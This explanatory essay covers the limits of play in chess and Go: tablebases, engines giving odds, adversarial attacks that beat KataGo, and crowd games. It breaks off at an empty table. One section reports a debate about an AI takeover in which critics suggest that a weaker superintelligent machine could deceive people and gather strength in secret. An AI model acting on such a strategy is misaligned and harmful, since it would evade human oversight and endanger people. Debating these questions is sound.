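Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but programmers have solved its endgames. A tablebase is a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with a certain set of pieces. A program builds one like this:

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate as lost for the side to move.
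3. It marks a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
4. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new to mark. The remaining positions are draws.

Suppose Black has only a king, with two legal moves, and White's queen can give mate after either. Both of the resulting positions are won for White, so step 4 marks Black's position as lost. Step 3 then marks as won any position from which White can move to it. Captures and promotions lead to different sets of pieces, so the program has to complete the tables for those sets first.

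A game of chess starts with 32 pieces, but complete tables exist only for positions with seven or fewer. A king and queen against a king can stand in about 37,000 different ways, ignoring reflections. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions with seven pieces, for which the tables have been complete since 2018, and about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ with eight. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, describes tables for the eight-piece positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These are only 1.3 per cent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of those that players reach. The tables take up 63 tebibytes, and Lichess does not expect a full eight-piece set any time soon.

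Tablebases let us check human play directly. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that a single bishop move saved the game in a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, and the new tables confirm it. Other positions are entirely beyond human ability. IRLchess' *Tablebase revelations* (2026) reports an eight-piece win that takes 584 moves, although under tournament rules a player could claim a draw long before the end.

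Engines also misjudge some endings. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes an engine that finds the right move in a won position but rates the position as only slightly better. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked position that a beginner could judge correctly. White has extra pieces but no way through, and Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning until it searches deep enough to find the draw. Such mistakes seldom affect the engine's results. A tester quoted in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* ran 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tablebases and Stockfish without them. The difference was about one Elo point, which is within the margin of error.

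### The unknown value of the starting position

A result the mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 implies that exactly one of three things is true of chess: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Chess has around 5 × 10⁴⁴ positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers. That is far too many to find out which is true by the method used to solve checkers. *Fairer Chess* (2021) describes it as an open question whether White can force a win.

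Most of the evidence suggests that perfect play would end in a draw. In correspondence chess, players may take weeks over a move and consult engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (Glickman, 2025) reports that about 95 per cent of games between top correspondence players end in draws, and that weaker players draw far less often. According to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), draws also became more common in classical over-the-board chess after Stockfish 12 came out in September 2020. In 36 of the next 38 months, the draw rate was higher than in any month between 2015 and the pandemic. The cause is uncertain, because the study had no data on who used the engine and the pandemic interrupted play at the same time. *Black is OK. White has a problem*, a Hindustan Times column, attributes the change to engines finding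 adequate defences for Black in openings that players used to think unplayable.

None of this is proof. If White had a forced win that depended on an idea no engine can find, the engines would still draw with each other.

### Why ratings bunch near the ceiling

Suppose that perfect play does lead to a draw. Then a draw is the most anyone can get against a perfect player. A program that draws 90 per cent of its games against one and loses the rest has an average score of 0.45. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference gives

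$$D = 400 \log_{10} \frac{1-E}{E} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 35$$

where $E$ is the program's average score and $D$ is how far its rating is below the perfect player's.

| Games drawn against a perfect player | Average score | Elo points below perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.495 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 35 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 191 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 512 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 920 |

A program that goes from drawing 1 per cent of its games against a perfect player to drawing 10 per cent gains about 400 Elo points. Going from 90 per cent to 99 per cent removes nine tenths of its remaining losses but adds only about 30 points. Strong programs may therefore still be improving a lot when their ratings have almost stopped rising. Correspondence players ran into this problem, and in 2023 their federation replaced its Elo-based system with one designed by Glickman, in which the chance of a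 draw depends on the players' strength.

One commenter in the *When do brains beat brawn in chess* discussion says that some people think the best programs could nearly draw "against God". The correspondence results allow a rough estimate of the gap between these programs and perfect play. If 5 per cent of games between equals have a winner, each player loses about 2.5 per cent. A player who lost no more often than that to a perfect opponent would score 0.4875 per game, which corresponds to a gap of 9 rating points. The true gap is probably larger, because a stronger opponent sets harder problems and punishes mistakes that an equal would miss.

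Perfect play may not have a single rating. In a drawn position several moves usually keep the draw, and a perfect player could choose any of them. One that always aimed for a quick repetition would draw with grandmasters, while one that kept the game complicated would beat them nearly every time. Neither would ever lose, but their ratings would be hundreds of points apart. So any rating given for perfect play depends on assumptions about how the player chooses among equally sound moves, whom it plays, and that chess is a draw.

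Draws also make it hard to tell which of two engines is better. *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* records that Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 23 wins to 16, with 61 draws, in the 2020 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship's 18th season. Testers now often start from openings that give one side a clear advantage and have the engines play each opening twice, once from each side. The better engine is more likely to win when it has the advantage and to avoid losing when it doesn't. The 50,000 Stockfish games in the tablebase test started from such openings, and only 45 per cent were draws.

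### Starting without a piece

Stronger chess players have long made games against weaker opponents interesting by giving "odds", which means removing one of their own pieces before the start. A perfect player with an extra knight or rook would almost certainly win every game, so a program that gives such odds can win or draw only if its opponent makes a mistake.

Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero for these games, and the grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the programs on his home computers. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the scores of the first two grandmaster matches at knight odds, and VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports how Benjamin's match ended. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* covers Hikaru Nakamura's three matches. The table adds results from other posts by the project and its members. Times are for the human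 player, with the seconds added after each move. Leela moves at blitz speed or faster.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | rapid and blitz | 3–7 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 min + 10 s | 15–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | rapid and blitz | 9½–4½ |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 3½–4½ |
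| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | 3 min + 2 s | 8½–½ |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Xiong's result came from a public challenge that offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) says that several other grandmasters tried and failed. The next best result at that speed was by the international master Felix Xie, who lost to Leela 32–25. Nakamura also drew a match at full queen odds in bullet chess, the fastest form of the game.

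Humans do much better against Leela at odds when they have more time to think. In blitz at rook odds, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of about 2,900. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela's performance rating in the slow games there was only 2,321. Most of the Jerusalem players were aged between 12 and 23 and may have been better than their ratings, but that could hardly explain a gap of nearly 600 points. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess a player rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. If he is right, Carlsen should win a slow match with either extra piece.

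These break-even points show roughly how far ahead the programs are. A 2,600-rated grandmaster plays evenly with a program rated well over 3,600 when the program starts without a knight, so the knight makes up for about 1,000 Elo points. It makes up for much less among weaker players, who are less able to use the advantage and often lose a piece by accident anyway. Kaufman puts the value of a knight at perhaps 600 points for a player rated 1,800 and about 50 for an average eight-year-old.

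Even masters find it hard to beat a strong chess program with an extra rook. In Jerusalem nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Lichess with Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Benjamin, who had been IBM's grandmaster consultant for Deep Blue's 1997 match, showed how to win at knight odds. He won his first two games by keeping the pawns locked and symmetrical, which gave Leela few opportunities, and later protected his lead by taking draws by repetition in good positions.

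### Playing the opponent

An ordinary engine does much worse when it starts with missing pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, with an estimated rating of about 1,100, describes playing Stockfish 14 this way. When Stockfish had no queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, and when it had no bishops, about half. When Stockfish was missing one rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and took about 30 more to win one. When it was missing one knight, titotal lost every game.

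Stockfish assumes that its opponent will always find the best reply, which works well in an even game. But when the engine is a queen down, every move loses against best play, and the search has no good way to tell a hopeless move from one that would give a person trouble. Suppose one move loses slowly but leaves a simple win that an amateur would find 95 per cent of the time. Another loses quickly, but only to a reply that the amateur would find 40 per cent of the time, and any other reply loses the game for the amateur. Stockfish would choose the first move and win 5 per cent of the games, while a program that expected human mistakes would choose the second and win 60 per cent. According to one commenter, Stockfish shows the same fault in lost endings, where its king often runs away to delay mate, which leaves the rest of its position undefended and makes the win easier.

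The Leela volunteers began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. They then trained new networks on knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The resulting program avoids exchanges even when that makes its position objectively worse, and Lichess notes that it heads for unusual pawn structures in which people have little experience. Navara beat the version with contempt alone 7–3, while Liang, who had almost the same rating as Navara, lost 9½–4½ to the specialised network. The matches were short, but they imply a gain of almost 300 Elo points.

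A game therefore has at least two task ceilings. One is the result a player can guarantee against any opponent, which is what a tablebase gives. For the side giving queen odds, that result is presumably a loss. The other is the best average score anyone could get against real people. Nobody has calculated that score, but the odds programs have raised the best known one well above what Stockfish achieved.

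### Material against skill

titotal ran the experiment to answer a comparison by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had likened humanity's chances in a fight with a superintelligent machine to those of an amateur against a grandmaster, and argued that the details hardly matter because you cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen, so there will always be some imbalance of resources that no intelligence can overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, they might have every army in the world on their side, while the machine still depended on them for electricity.

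The general principle is correct, and in chess it can be proved without experiments. The tablebase for king and queen against king shows that the side with the queen can force mate within ten moves from almost every position, however intelligent the defender is.

Critics on LessWrong mostly disputed how large the imbalance has to be. They objected that titotal had tested Stockfish, which was not designed to play at a material disadvantage. One critic put the Lichess rating of the Leela version that gives queen odds at 2,000 to 2,900, depending on the time limit. titotal's own Lichess ratings were 1,200 in blitz and 1,600 in rapid, so the extra queen that let titotal beat Stockfish would probably not be enough against Leela. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a player would need a Lichess rating of about 2,550 to break even at queen odds in blitz with five minutes a side. At knight odds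 his estimate was 3,200, which is higher than Carlsen's rating.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of Leela's results against ordinary players on Lichess, suggests that its own figures somewhat overstate Leela's strength. In the comments, someone who had only ever played about 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela on roughly the ninth attempt when it started without its bishops and knights. The same person had lost several times when it started without its queen. The player reasoned that superhuman search helps most when there is a lot to search. With only a queen and two rooks, Leela had few ways to set traps, and each exchange left it with fewer.

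If that is right, skill should overcome a larger disadvantage in a setting with more options, and critics argue that the real world offers more options than chess. A machine with few resources could make alliances, deceive people, gather strength in secret and avoid a fight until it expected to win. It also would not have to take turns with its opponent. titotal had already conceded that secret information, new technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side, but thought that the imbalance of resources could also be far greater than being a queen down. Another commenter doubted that intelligence would decide a single contest in such an uncertain world.

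Odds matches can settle part of this disagreement. They show that superior intelligence does not win from every starting position, and that humans can lose even with an advantage that looks decisive on paper. They also give a reason to distrust estimates of how much advantage is enough, since a different training method changed the answer within a year while the rules stayed the same. The matches cannot show how much advantage would be enough in a conflict outside chess. Kaufman can say what a rook is worth because the Leela programs have played more than a million games at odds, all under the same rules, and nobody has comparable data on soldiers, money or electricity.

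## What human players had missed, and where superhuman Go programs still lose

Go is a better test than chess of how much centuries of expert study can miss. When AlphaZero appeared in 2017, chess players had been training with superhuman engines for years, so some of their knowledge came from machines. Go programs could not beat professionals on equal terms until 2015, so professionals had worked out nearly everything they knew by themselves. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) traces rulebooks for the modern game back to the year 557, so players had had a long time to study it.

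In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board with 361 points. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far more than chess, so nobody can find the task ceiling by the method that solved checkers.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

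In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Earlier programs had beaten players of the top professional rank only with a head start of four or five stones, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Its most famous move, the 37th of the second game, broke with professional tradition. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann et al., 2022) reports that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000.

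AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play, using a method that DeepMind later adapted for chess in AlphaZero. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Another version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. Ke said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, 2019, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*). A few months later AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, so even the program that beat Ke was well below the task ceiling.

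No human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, according to Beheim, while DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower would win about one game in 1,600. That figure is as uncertain as the ones for chess engines.

### How many stones ahead

Handicaps give a more direct measure. The weaker player puts two or more stones on the board before the game starts, and two stones are worth about 18 or 19 points. In an interview in Lantz's *go lives* (2026), a speaker says that the program FineArt gives two stones to any professional who challenges it online and wins about 90 per cent of the games. Those games are casual, with a minute for each move.

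Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, did better in a serious match in July 2026. The website Live in the Future reports that he beat KataGo, a leading open-source program, 2–1 with a two-stone head start in each game. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to *World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*, so he gave up only about 7 points of his head start.

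Other professionals probably need a larger handicap. In the forum thread *Code Name* (2026), one contributor expected three or four stones, based on games from 2024. Another recalled that before AlphaGo, some professionals had claimed they would always beat God, meaning a perfect player, with three or perhaps four stones. That could still be right for Shin, but it now looks optimistic for most professionals, because imperfect programs may already be able to give them that many.

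These estimates are rough. In *KataGo : How many stones ?* (2020), Vargo found that KataGo could give many handicap stones to a program of professional strength, but suspected that the weaker program played too cautiously once it was far ahead. On the other hand, human opponents might do worse against a program trained to exploit them. Leela Chess Zero became much better at giving odds after such training, but KataGo does not adapt to its opponent's habits.

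How far the best human falls short depends heavily on how we measure it. Eighteen points is only 5 per cent of the board, which suggests that he understands most of what matters in Go, but without those points he would lose almost every game.

### What professionals learned from the programs

Lee said that AlphaGo made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, looked at how professional play changed after his defeat. They collected 5.8 million moves from the openings of professional games between 1950 and 2021, up to the 60th move of each game. For every position they had KataGo choose its own move, and then scored the human's move by

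$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{AI}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

where DQI stands for Decision Quality Index, and the two $W$s are the chances of winning, in per cent, that KataGo estimates after its own move and after the human's. If KataGo's move would give a 54 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 51 per cent, the player's DQI is 97.

The quality of human players' moves hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, which surprised the researchers, and then rose sharply. In their statistical model, moves that departed from every earlier recorded game improved by 1.11 points, while other moves improved by 0.60 points. These new moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves on average before AlphaGo, and were 0.09 points worse afterwards.

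Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 percentage points per move raises the chance of winning by about 18 percentage points, if the opponent plays no better than before.

Professionals did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, and when Shin and colleagues removed those, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. The improvement also appeared after move 20, by which time nearly every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. One weakness of the study is that it used KataGo to rate the moves. Where KataGo evaluates a position wrongly, a player who has learned to play like it will seem to have improved.

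*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that makes it likely that programs caused the change, which the timing alone does not prove. Korean players who had no access to the programs during army service did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also cites a study in which the gain levelled off at two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players improved more.

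The 66 flat years matter more than the rise for the question of a ceiling. Full-time professionals in several countries made almost no progress between 1950 and 2015, then began to improve soon after they could study better play. An observer in 2015 might have concluded from the lack of progress that they were near the limit of the game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players mostly learned by studying the programs' moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to take new ideas out of AlphaZero's chess network directly. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers it calculates internally as it processes a position. They worked as follows:

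1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve ideas that the program had learned late.
2. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines from its search. They looked for a simple vector $v$ with $v \cdot z^{+} \ge v \cdot z^{-}$ at each step, where $z^{+}$ are the activations along the chosen line and $z^{-}$ those along a worse one. The inequality is reversed for a plan that avoids something.
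3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. They took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions of this kind, trained it on some of them and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder.

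Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the scores are anonymous. After a first set, the players studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
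|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, so that White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The grandmaster had put the bishop on a natural square straight away, without provoking the pawn move, and the same sacrifice would then have lost.

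The players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped rule this out, but the experiment had none.

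### Knowledge or calculation

A program can beat people by calculating more, by reasoning better with what people already know, or by knowing things they do not. Four worked examples of a concept cannot make a grandmaster calculate faster, so if the improvement is real, the grandmasters must have fallen short partly because they lacked knowledge, including knowledge of when a familiar rule does not apply. They still missed more than half of the new puzzles, and some of those may have needed more calculation than a person can manage.

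Go gives stronger evidence that human players' shortfall was not mainly in calculation. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put KataGo's threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits per move, where a visit is one short simulation in its search. Stockfish probably needs to examine about a million positions to match the human champion at chess. A person can consider dozens of positions before a move, so most of KataGo's superiority must come from how well its network judges them.

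KataGo has that judgement before the game begins, and in that sense it is knowledge. People may not be able to learn all of it, because it is spread over millions of parameters and KataGo acquired it from far more games than anyone could play. Professionals have been able to study such programs since 2017 and still need a handicap against them.

### How much the programs found that was new

The essay *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* uses chess to argue that superhuman programs find little that is alien to people. (ANI is artificial narrow intelligence, such as a chess program.) AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, but found no secret way to win. Experts can follow most of its moves. It controls the centre, protects its king and attacks weaknesses, as people do, but more effectively and consistently. The essay's author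 expects a superintelligence to improve factories and power plants in much the same way.

There is good evidence that AlphaZero learned many human chess concepts without ever seeing a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained simple models to use the network's activations to predict quantities that chess players use. If such a model succeeds on positions it has not seen, the network must contain the information in some form. Many human concepts passed this test. The paper's 2021 preprint adds that AlphaZero's opening knowledge developed rapidly at about the same time as many of these concepts appeared.

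But the test can only detect concepts researchers already have, so it cannot show how much else the network contains. Schut and colleagues estimated this crudely by comparing activations in one late layer of the network. Those from human games spanned 7,857 dimensions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269, about 5 per cent more. This is consistent with AlphaZero having added only a little, but a count of dimensions doesn't measure how much each one matters.

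Commenters on the essay replied that Go had more left to discover. By 2023 the best programs were playing different openings from those of 2015, including some moves that professionals had thought bad, such as invading a corner at its "3-3 point" very early in the game. Professionals have since adopted many of these ideas. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded more generally that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in domains that are more complicated and less well understood. A superintelligence has no advantage at noughts and crosses, and he placed chess much nearer to noughts and crosses than to the real world. At the other extreme, he thought modern Russia could easily conquer the Earth of the eleventh century, although the people on both sides would belong to the same species.

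Another commenter thought it at least as likely that the returns to intelligence diminish sooner in a complicated domain. Russia would win with its factories and weapons, but it is much less clear that 200 people with only modern knowledge could win.

Go supports Yudkowsky less clearly than the new openings suggest. Beheim analysed 118,348 human games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had only a modest, brief effect on how players open. The mix of first and second moves changed sharply in 2018 but soon settled, and the main families of openings are still those people developed in the twentieth century. Programs that learned without human games arrived at similar openings, so human theory had been largely right about them. But Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves, and the invasions that surprised professionals come later. People seem to have found the broad outline of good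 opening play but misjudged many of the details.

Chess and Go are also only two games, and their histories differ. Go players met superhuman ideas all at once, whereas chess players had been learning from machines for years. Beheim notes that human chess improved noticeably after Deep Blue, especially among young players. Comparing AlphaZero with the chess theory of 2017 therefore understates what machines have contributed overall.

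### Losing to a weak player

KataGo had been available to the public for three years when researchers found that it would lose to a program that could not beat amateurs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this program, the adversary, only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict how KataGo would reply. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

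The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until just before the adversary captures the whole ring, often until one move before. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

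People can use the same method. One of the researchers, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without a computer's help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would let a professional beat any normal opponent. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs, including FineArt.

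Earlier, weaker Go programs also had faults of this kind. In 1995 two promising young players lost to HandTalk after giving it a 13-stone handicap. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker amateur, gave it 20 stones and won, because he had studied its weaknesses over many games, according to the match records at computer-go.info.

An Elo rating cannot represent results like these. Suppose that KataGo beats an amateur in 999 games out of 1,000, and that the amateur beats the adversary in nine out of ten. The Elo scale multiplies these odds, so it predicts that KataGo will beat the adversary about 9,000 times for every loss, but KataGo loses nearly every game. A rating summarises results against the opponents a player has faced, and until 2022 none of KataGo's opponents played like the adversary. KataGo is superhuman on average against those opponents, but it falls short of perfect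 play, which would guarantee a result against every opponent, because it has a weakness that most beginners could learn to avoid.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved networks. They also tried their own defence, training KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds.

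| KataGo's defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91 per cent came from a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and cannot legally take one back. All the other adversaries in the table used variants of the ring. The defences made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply, but each network learned to handle the shapes it had seen and failed on slightly different ones. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on another kind of neural network, a vision transformer, and it had the same weakness.

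Researchers suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that knows about a danger it has overlooked. If self-play is the cause, this is a method ceiling, and a different kind of training might remove it. People find the variants of the attack no harder to counter than the original, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. The copies of KataGo in these matches could not learn from their defeats, so the same trick kept working, whereas a professional who had lost that way once would watch for it in the next game.

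## Crowds, teams and organisations compared with the best individual

No one person could run a hospital or design an airliner, but groups of people do both. Some people who expect machines to far surpass humans take this as evidence that a single person's ability is not the limit of intelligence. If a group can do what none of its members could do alone, then something more capable than any individual human mind already exists.

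The argument requires comparing groups with the best individual, because a group beating its average member is unsurprising. Chess allows this comparison, since large crowds have on several occasions played together in a single game against a champion.

### Two games against the world

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, began a game against the World Team, which was open to anyone with an internet connection. Microsoft hosted the game and appointed four teenage players to coach the team. Each coach recommended a move every day, the participants voted, and the team played the move with the most votes. Magnus Carlsen played under similar rules on Chess.com in 2025. His game was "freestyle" chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so nobody could rely on memorised openings.

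| | Kasparov v the World, 1999 | Carlsen v the World, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the team | over 50,000 | over 143,000 |
| Votes on a typical move | about 5,000 | about 16,000 |
| Coaches | 4 | 5 |
| Time per move | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Length | 62 moves in four months | 32 moves in six weeks |
| Result | Kasparov won | draw |

The size of the 1999 team is Microsoft's own count. The 2025 figures come from *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, by TarjeiJS. The total of 508,000 votes is about 16,000 a move, so only about one member in nine voted on a typical turn.

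Both crowds played better than people expected. Kasparov said he had put more effort into his game than into any other in his career, and that he often could not tell who was winning. Chess.com had predicted an easy win for Carlsen, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw*. Carlsen thought he was slightly better after the opening, but said the World never gave him a chance from then on.

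Most other crowds have done less well. Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, easily beat a World Team before Kasparov's game. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player* that Viswanathan Anand checkmated a team of about 70,000 in 2024, and that Carlsen beat a team from Norway in 2014. Carlsen had also drawn with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11. Crowds drew two of these six games and lost four.

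The 2025 draw is weaker evidence of superhuman play than it looks. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, and if so, a perfect team could not have beaten Carlsen unless he made a mistake. The draw shows that the crowd avoided serious errors, but it doesn't show how strong the crowd was. Everyone on the team could also have consulted a free chess program far stronger than Carlsen, and there is no way to tell from the votes how many did. In 1999 both sides used programs openly, though the programs of the time were much weaker.

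### Why so many players did not beat one

A reader of Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* had voted in the 1999 game and had been sure that Kasparov would destroy the World. He reasoned that most voters would follow one coach or another more or less at random, and that a random choice among weaker players' suggestions could hardly be stronger than those players.

Another reader pointed out that voting removes many bad moves. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. If half of 5,000 voters pick one at random and the other half split evenly between two sensible moves that the coaches recommended, each bad move gets about 83 votes and each sensible one gets more than 1,200. The random voters do no harm because they do not agree with each other. Voting in 1999 was sometimes very random, and on one turn 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves.

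The method fails when many people make the same mistake. On the fifth move of the Carlsen game, 35 per cent of the voters chose a natural-looking bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing. The move the team played won by only 700 votes.

It also fails when only a few people know best. Marko and Haworth (1999) estimate in *The Kasparov-World Match* that 90 to 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. The serious analysis took place on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people did most of the useful work. One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, read the board, corresponded with several grandmasters, and published a tree of possible moves and replies that showed which ideas people had already refuted. The World Team followed her recommendation on every turn from move 10 to move 50.

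Then the voters began to go against the analysts. On move 52 the board and Krush agreed on one king move, but two other coaches preferred another, which narrowly won the vote and lost the team time. Two moves later the team made the error that lost the game in theory, although Kasparov would have needed up to 83 moves to checkmate. On move 58 an email failure kept Krush's recommendation off the site, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. The honesty of the vote was also in doubt. One member showed how easy it was to cheat by casting 5 per cent of the votes for a single move himself.

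The World Team played worse at the end than its own best analysts would have. A group benefits from its best member's knowledge only if it can recognise who is right.

Nielsen nevertheless counts the game as a triumph of mass collaboration. He argues that Krush combined many people's best ideas into play stronger than any player's in history, except possibly Kasparov's at his peak. A tournament player who commented on the essay thought that the crowd hardly mattered, and that Kasparov was really playing Krush and a few grandmasters. Kasparov was only 300 to 400 rating points above Krush, and a day per move reduces such gaps because players can consult books and analyse on a real board rather than in their heads. The commenter would have bet on three 2,500-rated grandmasters, working together, to beat Kasparov at that speed.

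Krush insisted that many people had contributed ideas, but the number who made a real difference was closer to 20 than to 50,000. Another 50,000 similar voters would have changed very little.

### What averaging can do, and where it stops

When people estimate a number, we can calculate how much a larger crowd helps. Suppose $n$ people guess the weight of an ox. Each person's error has variance $s^2$, so $s$ is a typical error, and any two people's errors have correlation $r$. The correlation is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's, and 1 if everyone makes the same error.

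The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$. There are $n$ variances of $s^2$, and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$, which gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2}{n^2} = s^2 \left( r + \frac{1-r}{n} \right)$$

The second part in the brackets shrinks as the crowd grows, but the first part, $r$, stays the same. If $r$ is 0.2, the variance for a crowd of ten is 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 0.28, times one person's. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls to 53 per cent of one person's. As the crowd grows without limit, the variance falls towards 0.2 times one person's and the typical error towards 45 per cent.

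| People | Typical error if r = 0 | if r = 0.2 | if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
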